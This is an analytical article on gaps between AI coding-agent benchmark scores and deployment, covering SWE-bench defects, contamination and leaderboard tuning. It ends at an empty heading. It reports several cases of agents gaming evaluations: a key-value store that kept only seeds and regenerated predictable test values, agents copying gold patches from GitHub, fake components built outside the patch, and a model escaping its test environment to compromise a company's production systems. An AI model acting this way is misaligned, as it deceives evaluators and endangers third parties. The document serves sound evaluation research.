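# Why AI agents fail differently on benchmarks and in deployment

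## What a benchmark measures and what a deployment demands

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can edit files, call services or browse the web as well as answer questions. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an environment to work in and a rule for scoring the result. In deployment, companies and private users run the same agents on their own systems, where a wrong action can cost money or destroy data. Benchmark scores and experience in deployment often disagree. An agent with a high score may disappoint its users, while a faulty test or a poor set-up can make an agent look weaker than it is.

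### One bug in two settings

Suppose a company's billing code charges customers for two plans when they switch mid-month, and someone asks an agent to fix it.

People who build a benchmark task from such a bug need one that somebody has already fixed. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, each task combines a problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub, the change that the project's developers later accepted, and tests that fail before that change and pass after it (*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, 2026). The agent receives the text of the report and works on a copy of the code from before the fix. Testers can discard this copy and rebuild it for the next attempt. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs the loop. When the agent stops, the grader decides whether it solved the task. Here the grader is the set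 of tests, and the outcome is a one or a zero. The benchmark score is the average of these outcomes.

When an employee at the company asks for the same fix, the first difference is that the text is shorter, perhaps just a line about billing looking wrong for people who change plans. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the problem texts of two benchmarks in the SWE-bench family. The real requests contained 1.4 kinds of information on average (such as a statement of the problem, steps to reproduce it or details of the environment), compared with 2.9 in the benchmark texts. Steps to reproduce the problem appeared in 8.9% of the real requests and 66.9% of the benchmark texts. Almost two thirds of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem. The paper infers that benchmarks probably overestimate performance in real use. That is plausible, but the counts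 alone don't prove it, because a user who writes one line can answer a follow-up question, and an agent can find much of the missing detail in the code. Gathering that detail is still extra work, which the benchmark's builders have already done.

The environment is different too. The company's code is connected to a database of real invoices and to a payment provider, and colleagues keep changing the code while the agent works. Nobody can reset any of this, so if the agent tests its fix by issuing a refund, the money goes to the customer.

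The company decides how much the agent may do inside the harness. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among the agents in production or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Some teams let their agent read production systems but not change them, and some kept old models running because a newer one broke the prompts and checks around it. Those limits may have loosened since 2025, but they mean a benchmark score for an agent running freely can describe a configuration that a company would never deploy.

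Grading also differs in deployment. A bug that nobody has fixed yet has no ready-made tests for the fix, so a colleague reads the change. Later, customers look at their invoices, and at the end of the quarter an accountant looks at the totals. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of those who answered the question (only 31 did) relied on people to check the agent's output, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set of their own. Code is relatively easy to check, since a program either compiles or doesn't, and existing tests catch some mistakes within minutes. One team with an agent for insurance work learned of errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. These workplaces also have no close equivalent of a benchmark score. The interviewed teams commonly measured how long the work took with and without the agent.

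### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a vocabulary for these differences. A developer or an agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it. The evaluator checks P against written requirements R, under a model M of the environment in which the program will run. ("Model" here means a simplified picture of the world and has nothing to do with language models.) The work stops when

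E(P, R, M) = pass.

That formula omits both the intent I of the people who want the program and the real world W in which it will run. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W.

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores from scratch. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it on request. The agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster on YCSB, a standard test workload for such databases. After about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. YCSB generates its test values from the key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for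 each key and recomputed the value whenever a client asked for it. Every read returned the right bytes, so the program passed the correctness checks, but it would have been useless to anyone with their own data to store.

Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever clients give it, and the test values were predictable, while real values are arbitrary. The first point is open to dispute, because the correctness rule already required a read to return the last value written, and no program can do that for random bytes without storing them somewhere. On this reading, better test data alone would have exposed the trick. Liu and colleagues mostly recommend better test data, with hidden randomness in the values in every run, along with tests that restart the store or put its memory under pressure.

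Two other episodes from the same project show the gaps separately. In one, the specification gave the store a memory budget of 8 GB. The first working version used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of the test, because nobody had thought to specify that the program should leave some memory free. Once the team added a line about headroom, the agent left about 15% free. This was a gap in the requirements, which the test happened to reveal at once. In the other episode, the team tested a store on a recorded workload from Meta whose keys were closely packed whole numbers. The agent's program used each key directly as a position in an array, which is fast and, for those keys, correct. With text or scattered numbers as keys, entries would have collided and the store would have returned wrong values without any error message. The requirements were fine in this case, but the test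 data was more regular than the data a store could meet in deployment.

Both can happen with the billing bug. Someone who asks for customers to pay for only one plan hasn't specified whether the company should refund those it has already overcharged. And the test data may contain only customers who pay monthly in dollars, while the company also has yearly contracts in euros.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that better requirements and richer tests can narrow the gaps, but that people can never certify them closed in an open, changing world. People often recognise what they wanted only when they see something else, and even a fuller description of the world leaves things out. They make an exception for bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where one line states the whole intent and a tester can list every input. They also distinguish a third problem, the evaluation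 gap, in which a program may pass its tests but break the written requirement under conditions that M includes. More tests, or a formal proof, can in principle close that gap. They support their argument with examples but don't estimate how often either of the first two gaps does damage, or how much.

### Success rate and pass^k

Benchmarks usually report a success rate, the share of tasks the agent solves with one attempt per task. A company that runs the same job every night needs to know whether the agent will get it right every time. Pass^k (read "pass to the k") measures this as the probability that the agent solves the same task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, then pass^k for that task is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

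For a whole benchmark, the success rate is the average of p over the tasks, and pass^k is the average of p^k. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore differ widely in pass^k. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, an erratic agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a success rate of 90% and a pass^8 of 43%. A steady agent that always solves 90 of the tasks and never solves the other ten has the same success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%.

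The two agents look identical on a leaderboard with one attempt per task, but they call for different precautions at work. A company can find out which jobs the steady agent fails and keep those away from it, while somebody has to check every result from the erratic one. The steady agent also has its own risk, because the ten tasks it always fails may all concern the same kind of customer, who then gets a wrong invoice every month.

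Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cites a result from τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, where agents built on GPT-4 succeeded in 60% of single runs but managed eight successes in a row on only 25% of tasks. The drop shows that the agents were unreliable, but their failures must also have clustered heavily on certain tasks, while they solved others nearly every time. If they had had a 60% chance on every task, the figure for eight runs would have been below 2%.

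Mehta uses "pass@8" to mean eight successes in a row, whereas pass@k usually means at least one success in k attempts. The usual figure rises with k, and for the 90% agent it is practically 100% at k = 8. Mehta's rates for single runs and for eight successes in a row are also not directly comparable, because the repeated runs covered only 60 of the paper's 300 tasks. One of the six agents has a higher rate for eight successes in a row (72.8%) than for single runs (70.3%), which could not happen if both rates came from the same set of tasks.

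### Four meanings of "failure"

A statement that an agent "fails 30% of the time" can refer to quite different events.

- **The grader rejects the result.** The tests for the billing fix do not pass. The agent may have got it wrong, or the tests may be faulty and turn away a correct fix.
- **The user rejects the result.** The tests pass, but the reviewer will not accept the change, because it is hard to maintain or because she also wanted the old invoices corrected.
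- **The agent does harm outside the task.** The fix is right, and along the way the agent has deleted a table of customer records. A grader that only runs the billing tests gives full marks.
- **Nobody notices.** The change passes the tests and the review, and from then on it overcharges customers on yearly contracts by a small amount.

One run can fit several of these categories. Harm outside the task can also occur during an evaluation. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

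Unnoticed failures are the hardest to count because failure rates based on complaints or rejected work leave them out. The key-value store would have gone unnoticed if its speedup had been small enough to look normal. Krentsel and colleagues call it a false acceptance when an evaluator approves a program that would violate its users' intent under some real condition. Sometimes that condition never arises and no harm follows. A program can also be good when tested but break months later, when a driver update leaves it with less memory.

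A June 2026 survey described in *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* provides some indirect evidence. Half of the 157 respondents, all at companies with 100 or more employees, reported deploying an agent or another language-model feature that passed internal tests and then caused a failure in front of customers. A quarter said this had happened more than once. The respondents selected themselves. The survey also counts companies, so a firm with one bad answer in a million counts the same as a firm whose agent fails daily.

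### The 37% figure and other gap statistics

A 37% gap between benchmarks and use is often cited. For instance, the business-services company Firstsource, in *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, presents the figure as the central finding of the CLEAR framework, based on production data from AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

In November 2025, Mehta proposed the CLEAR evaluation scheme (cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability). Mehta ran six agents on 300 purpose-built tasks and asked 15 practitioners how ready the results looked for deployment. The study did not measure a drop in performance from laboratory to production. The paper takes its 37% figure for that drop from research at AWS, which it attributes to the wrong authors.

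The title in the reference list leads to *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), which compares a single agent with a team of agents under a supervisor, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 software-development scenarios, the team reached the goal in 90% of cases and the single agent in 53%, a difference of 37 percentage points, or eleven scenarios. The difference was smaller for travel planning (30 points) and mortgages (10 points). Both the team and the single agent were tested in the laboratory, where language models played the users, made up the tools' responses and judged the outcomes. The report contains no production data, so it doesn't measure the difference between benchmarks and deployment.

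So the 37% figure is not evidence about deployment, and a better study would not produce a single figure that holds in every case. The size of the gap between benchmarks and deployment depends on the agent, the tasks and what counts as failure in each setting. If one rate counts failed tests and the other counts rejected work, the gap between them reflects the difference in standards as much as the difference in settings.

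Surveys of how many companies use agents in production can't supply the missing evidence of how well those agents work. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) collects five such figures and warns against reducing them to a single gap statistic: 57.3% from LangChain, 24% from Forrester, 11% from Deloitte, 5% from MIT's Project NANDA and, for use at scale, 2% from Capgemini. The figures differ largely because the surveys define production differently. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, which recruited people who build agents, 86 of 306 respondents (28%) had a system in production or in a pilot. Even a precise figure would measure only adoption. A company may have no agent in production because its lawyers objected or the price was too high, and a company that has one may be unhappy with it.

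## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: leaked answers and faulty tests

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of coding agents at the time, and recommended a successor called SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. On both benchmarks, some tests reject correct fixes, which lowers an agent's score, and some agents have had access to the answers, which raises it. Both errors can affect the same published score.

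### From GitHub issue to graded task

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with tasks built from resolved issues (problem reports) in 12 open-source Python projects. The reference solution is the developers' own code change, known as the gold patch, and the tests they submitted with it are used for grading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes the tests that check the fix from a second set that passes both before and after it, and catches changes that break something else. The agent never sees the tests, and solves the task only if all tests in both sets pass.

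Because these issues and tests weren't written as an exam, the tests check a fix that already existed, which may be one of several good ones, and the issue may leave out things that everyone in the discussion already knew.

In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI later had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept the 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported in August 2024 that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, about double its result on the original, so part of the early rise in scores came from removing bad tasks. Most of the remaining tasks were small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

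### Correct fixes that fail the tests

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the agents or the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 82 tasks, or 59.4%. In 49 of these (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow and passed only fixes written in one particular way. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too broad and checked for things that the task description never asked for. The other seven had other kinds of problems.

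The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of how the code is organised. The issue is a request for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function of that name when it loads, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could make the diagrams show the right types, which would satisfy a user who wanted this feature, but if it calls its function something else, it gets an import error before any diagram is checked.

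Tests that check more than the task describes often come from code changes that fixed several problems at once. In sympy-18199, a task from a mathematics library, the original change fixed three issues in one function. The task description covers only the third, but the tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and that is a minimum because the audit left out 362 of them. It is still well above an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently. Epoch had been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had flaws, partly because project maintainers had accepted every fix and three reviewers had checked every task. Epoch's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*,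 now carries the label "Flawed".

If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. We would therefore expect roughly the slowdown seen near 80% even if agents were still improving quickly.

OpenAI's selection also made the audit likely to miss tests that were too lenient. Agents pass such tests, so tasks that have them rarely turn up among the failures. The audit could therefore find many more reasons why scores were too low than why they were too high.

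### Answers in the training data

GPT-5.2 solved 31 defective tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them was django-14725, from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The release notes for Django 4.1 do list the parameter. The model had evidently learned about later versions of Django in training, which let it infer what the tests required.

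An agent that remembers the developers' fix can pass an unfair test that fails agents working only from the issue and the code. Near the maximum score, the agent that has seen more of the answers will therefore rank higher. That advantage doesn't help with a company's own billing bug, because there is no existing fix for the agent to remember.

OpenAI also tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out memorised details. GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch for a Django login function from a fragment of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with a task's identifier, produced the gist of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix had removed from astropy, an astronomy library.

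The astropy example is the weakest because the lines that Claude quoted were part of the old code, which every agent can read during the test. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) reran these three tasks and six others five times each with the newer Claude Opus 4.6. On the two Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch every time, character for character, and the patches worked even though it had not seen the project's code. On the astropy task, its answers varied and began with an analysis of the problem. The study is very small, and both Django fixes are only a line or two long, so identical answers are weaker evidence of recall than they would be for a long patch. OpenAI published examples of recall but did not report how many of the 500 tasks they represent.

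### How much memory adds to a score

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure the effect. Developers usually train code models on recent copies of public projects, so a fix that was still in a project's code at the training cutoff was probably in the model's training data. They first check whether the model can reproduce the project's code, by giving it the beginnings of distinctive snippets and counting how often it completes them exactly. They then search the project's code, as it stood at the cutoff, for the fix. If both checks succeed, they count the task as contaminated.

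Wu and colleagues applied this to 159 leaderboard submissions and recalculated each agent's success rate on the remaining, "clean" tasks. Among the top ten submissions on Verified, the rate fell by up to 11.8%. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several programming languages, it fell by up to 55.9%. These are relative drops. Measured in percentage points, the drops on the two benchmarks are nearly the same.

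| Agent's model and benchmark | All tasks | Clean tasks | Relative drop | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), Verified | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness (2025), Verified | 70.4% | 62.1% | 11.8% | 8.3 |
| Doubao-Seed (2025), Verified | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 |
| Llama 4 (2025), Multi-SWE-bench | 15.6% | 6.9% | 55.9% | 8.7 |

The Llama figure is based on 58 tasks, of which the model solved four. At the original rate, it would have solved nine. Wu and colleagues also report that the effect shrinks from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. It does seem to be shrinking, but 5.2% is the lowest value for any 2025 model, and GPT-5, the newest model compared, is at 10.3%.

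Part of the drop comes from difficulty rather than memory, because the clean tasks are harder. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 14.4% of the clean tasks for the most recent models, compared with 8.4% of the full benchmark. If the clean tasks had the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, Claude's success rates on them would average about 65% instead of 62%, and the drop would be five points instead of eight. Doubao-Seed's drop would shrink from four points to about one. Most of the fixes in Verified are older than the training cutoffs, so most clean tasks are ones whose fix developers later removed or rewrote, and code that needs rewriting may be harder to begin with. But a model may have seen an older copy of the project that still contained the fix, in which case the method underestimates the effect of memory.

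Yang, Qin and colleagues set a stricter standard of evidence in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026). They examined nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, and considered three ways for answers to leak in each: through training, through look-ups during the test, and through the testing software. They couldn't rule out any of the 27 possible leaks, which was almost inevitable because they treated missing records as "unknown" and never as a sign of safety. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the testing software. For the set-up that uses 50 tasks from Verified, they could neither confirm a leak nor rule one out.

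They also repeated an earlier test of memory, in which a model is given the text of an issue, without the code, and has to name the files the fix changed. For comparison, they paired each benchmark task with another fix from the same project that had a similar date and size. On 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 71% on the benchmark tasks and 61% on the others when allowed three guesses. The ten-point difference is consistent with the model remembering the benchmark, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +23 points, so it may be chance. The comparison fixes were also public, so a model that had memorised the whole project would do well on both sets and show no difference.

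*SWE Atlas* takes a third approach. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, introduce a benchmark from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. It also uses public code, but experts wrote the task descriptions from scratch. To check for memorised solutions, the team compared the agents' successful patches with the gold patches. If A and B are the sets of lines that the two patches add, their overlap is

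J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. On tasks that ask the agent to restructure code without changing its behaviour, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that ask for new tests it was about 0.1.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, sharing "roughly a third to half" of their added lines with the gold patch. That figure understates the overlap, because for two patches of equal length, a J of 0.51 means that about two thirds of the lines match, and a J of 0.35 means about half. But restructuring mostly moves existing code, so a lot of overlap is natural. The team also did not see the cluster of near-identical patches that wholesale copying would produce. However, the check can't detect a small but decisive memory, such as an agent remembering only the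 name `edit_only` and writing everything else itself.

OpenAI holds that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training, while Wu and colleagues think the leaderboard still shows real progress. They may both be right, but about different ranges of scores. On the tasks that Wu and colleagues consider clean, the success rate rose from 12.9% with GPT-4 to 74.7% with Doubao-Seed, and it is hard to see how memorization could account for that. Memorization could more easily explain gains in the last few points below the ceiling, because many of the tasks still unsolved there have tests that an agent can hardly pass without inside knowledge.

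### SWE-bench Pro and its 30% of broken tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February because the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The fixes are longer than those in Verified. Each issue also comes with a list of requirements and a description of the functions the tests will call, which should in principle prevent cases like pylint-4551.

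The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

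This time the audit also covered lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put it at 4.1%. Most of the other defects, such as tests that accept only one implementation or check unstated requirements, had also appeared in Verified.

A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given these numbers. Excluding tasks whose main fault is a lenient test, 23% to 25% of the benchmark has defects that should make honest agents fail. If all of these tasks were impossible, scores could not exceed about 75% to 77%. Agents must be able to pass some of them by correctly guessing what the tests check, but they were also able to look up the answers.

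### Answers fetched during the test

An agent with internet access can find the original fix on GitHub. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates this from memorization because the two call for different remedies. What a model saw in training depends on the benchmark and the training data, so it is the same in every run. Whether an agent fetches an answer can vary between runs, depending on the access the harness gives it and how it uses that access. Writing new tasks after the training cutoff protects against memorization, but an agent can still search for the fix. Benchmark builders also can't guarantee that a score is free of fetched answers, because they don't control how others run the test.

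To keep agents from looking up the answers, Epoch AI runs Verified without a network connection and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue, because it contains the fix. Without such measures, the answers are not hard to find. When Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 tasks from Verified, 35 returned a page related to the task in the first ten results, and seven led directly to the solution.

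Agents differ in how often they turn to GitHub for code. Raghavendra and colleagues found agents looking for code there in only 4 of 210 attempts at the restructuring tasks, and all four attempts failed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, almost half the benchmark. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

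The 114 lost solutions amount to nearly 16 points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. Some of that drop could be due to chance, since agents don't solve the same tasks in every run. Dan and colleagues mention a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose results suggest that chance plays a small part. When that team blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, a more uneven split than chance alone would produce.

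The agent also copied answers on the other 237 tasks, but it could solve those tasks without them. Counting every copied answer would have overstated the inflation, putting it at 48 points, three times the loss that appeared when the agent had to work on its own. The agent may have solved some of the 237 tasks by remembering the same fixes from training.

### Version 2

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, went on to repair the benchmark. Language-model agents compared each task's instructions with its tests and looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every suspected defect from the two final audits. They changed the instructions and, with one small exception, left the tests alone. They added to the instructions any behaviour that the tests checked but the instructions didn't mention. A second engineer, who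 had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the tests.

The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Those 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 30% because the two count different things. Slightly more than half of the 480 had problems with the grading software or the test environment. The repair was often to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite, where an unrelated failure or a lack of memory could make a correct fix fail. Unstated requirements, the closest match to the defects in Verified, affected 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

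Agents could fail a task because its instructions lacked a single sentence. One task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac, and the tests require the name "Sample" for an application whose proper name the program can't read. Agents sensibly reported the name of its folder, "Sample.app", and failed. Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems that the team compared on this task solved it. Every configuration in the team's earlier tests had failed 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

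Under the new rules, the only thing an agent can reach on the network is the language model that drives it. The graders also apply its patch to a fresh copy of the project before running the tests. This matters because some agents that couldn't download a software component built a fake one outside their patch, and the old procedure would have given them credit for it.

### What a score of 99.4% shows

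On version 2, Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). Claude Fable 5.1 fails six, GPT-6 Astra fails about 20, and even the weakest of the eleven systems solves 87.2%. Every task is solved by at least one system, so all of them are solvable, and the old ceiling of around 80% looks like a product of the benchmark. When the instructions include everything the tests check, current agents can complete nearly all of these tasks without looking up the answers.

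The repair process may have raised the scores slightly. The team looked for defects by examining failed runs of agents built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so a task that one of these models failed was more likely to be corrected or removed than a task with a similar defect that both passed. Only 39 of the tasks flagged in the final audits were found through these runs alone, so the effect is probably a few points at most. That is still enough to cast doubt on the order of the top systems, and Dan and colleagues don't regard small differences between them as differences in ability. They offer a "Hard" selection of 51 tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it doesn't separate the top four systems either.

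Models may also have memorised the fixes, which were all public before the developers released these models. Blocking the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how much memorisation affects scores on version 2. The figures for Verified suggest an effect of several points at most for recent models, but they only cover models up to 2025, and memorised details matter less when the instructions state what the tests require.

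The repairs impose a larger limit on what the score shows. To make the grading fair, the engineers wrote down every requirement that the tests check, and a colleague confirmed that the text of each corrected instruction was enough to work from. Real requests usually contain far less detail, as the counts in *RealSWE* showed. SWE-bench Pro V2 measures more accurately than its predecessors whether an agent can carry out a complete specification, but not whether it can work out what the specification should be. The project's maintainers might also reject a patch that passes the tests.

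A company choosing an agent now learns more from a failure on the benchmark than from a pass, since nearly every system on the list would pass too. Dan and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to check new versions of a product, because failing a task that all recent systems solve probably means that something in the product has broken.

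## Public leaderboards and hidden tests: what happens when developers tune to a score

A benchmark score can rise faster than an agent's usefulness even if no answers have leaked. Customers choose models by their scores, so developers try changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.

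### How tuning raises a score

The simplest way to tune to a score is to try many versions and publish the best result. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of an agent, and each has a 55% chance of solving any task on a benchmark of 11 tasks. A typical version solves six. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will solve about 8.5 on average, or 77%. On new tasks, the winning version averages 55% again, because it was never better than the others. The effect shrinks as the benchmark grows. With 500 tasks, picking the best of ten adds only three to four points.

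Developers can also train a model on tasks that look like the benchmark's. Every SWE-bench task is a GitHub issue from a public project, while a company might want a new feature built from three internal libraries according to its own conventions. Microsoft argues that training improves models faster on the first kind of task than on the second. Developers can adapt the harness's prompts and retry rules to the benchmark too. Many benchmark harnesses are minimal, while a user's may include a dozen extensions and several instruction files.

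When developers pick the version of an agent that scored highest by luck, the gain disappears on any new set of tasks. Training and harness changes can bring real improvement, though it carries over better to new tasks of the same form than to other work. A hidden test, made of tasks that developers can't see, will therefore expose lucky picks, but it won't expose specialisation if its tasks have the same form as the public ones.

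Microsoft's article offers no data, and it goes too far in claiming that a score carries no information about uses the benchmark didn't test. It also advises readers to use scores to rule out weak models, which would make no sense if that claim were true.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the problem with a simple model. They write an agent's score s as

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

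where q is the agent's true quality, ξ is a systematic error (from tuning or leaked answers, for example), ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. A benchmark with high validity has tasks near the limit of what current agents can do, so the noise matters less. The model is purely theoretical, but it helps with reading the cases below. If tuning adds five points to every agent's score, all the scores are too high and the ranking is still right. The ranking suffers only if some agents gain more than others, or if noise swamps the differences between them.

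### A competition with 149 teams

In autumn 2025, an IBM-led group ran a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one of the competition's two tracks, the public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On that track, a high place on the public leaderboard seems not to have predicted a high hidden score.

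The competition is well suited to studying harness tuning because every agent ran on the same model, LLaMA-3-70B, and nobody could retrain it. Teams could change the prompts and code that produce a plan on the planning track, and the code that carries out the plan on the execution track. Each team had up to 50 attempts over seven and a half weeks. After each attempt, the team received a score on 11 public-phase tasks and a report on what had gone wrong, but never saw the questions the agent had been asked. At the end, the organisers ran each team's best-scoring submission from each track on 11 hidden tasks.

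Of the 149 registered teams, only 24 achieved a score above zero, and fewer still had hidden results on a given track.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with hidden results | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance, but thirteen teams are too few to establish that. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to +0.45 for the execution correlation and calls the result "suggestive only". The number of teams is also slightly doubtful, because the reported p-value of 0.71 fits a correlation over 11 teams, the number ranked on both tracks, better than one over 13. The first paper's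 appendix also gives the planning correlation as 0.62 instead of 0.69, with a p-value that again fits 11 teams.

Chance alone could explain most of the reshuffling. Each task was pass or fail and worth about nine points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from eight solved tasks to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven. If an agent has a 55% chance of solving each task, the difference between its scores on two sets of 11 tasks has a standard deviation of 2.3 tasks, so shifts of this size are ordinary. If the teams' true abilities also differed by a standard deviation of one task, which is plausible for agents built on the same model, the expected correlation between the two tests would be only about 0.27 even without tuning, and a result of −0.13 would not be unusual for 13 teams.

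A change of subject is an unlikely cause. Eight of the 11 hidden tasks listed in the paper concern machines that also appear in the public-phase tasks, although the paper describes the hidden tasks as coming from unseen classes of equipment. For example, one public-phase task is to summarize the events on a certain machine in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart is to do the same for the first week of that month.

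The planning track shows clearer signs of tuning, although its ranking held up fairly well, and much better than the execution track's. Its mean score fell by 11.3 points, equivalent to more than one task per team, while the execution mean barely moved. Teams submitted more planning runs than execution runs, and the organisers then picked each team's best, which inflates scores, as in the example with ten equal versions. The hidden tasks may also have been harder to plan for, even if they were no harder to execute.

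It is also unclear how much the teams' work improved their agents. The submissions that tied for the top public planning score of 72.73% included one nearly identical to the organisers' starter template and one with a prompt about twelve times as long. On the hidden tasks, the long prompt scored 63.64% and another submission from the tied group scored 54.55%, a difference of one task. That difference may reflect real progress that the public test was too coarse to show, or it may be luck.

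The winner also depended on the scoring formula. One part of the final score, meant to count for 10%, was on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had practically no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

### OWE-Bench: when the agent tunes its own work

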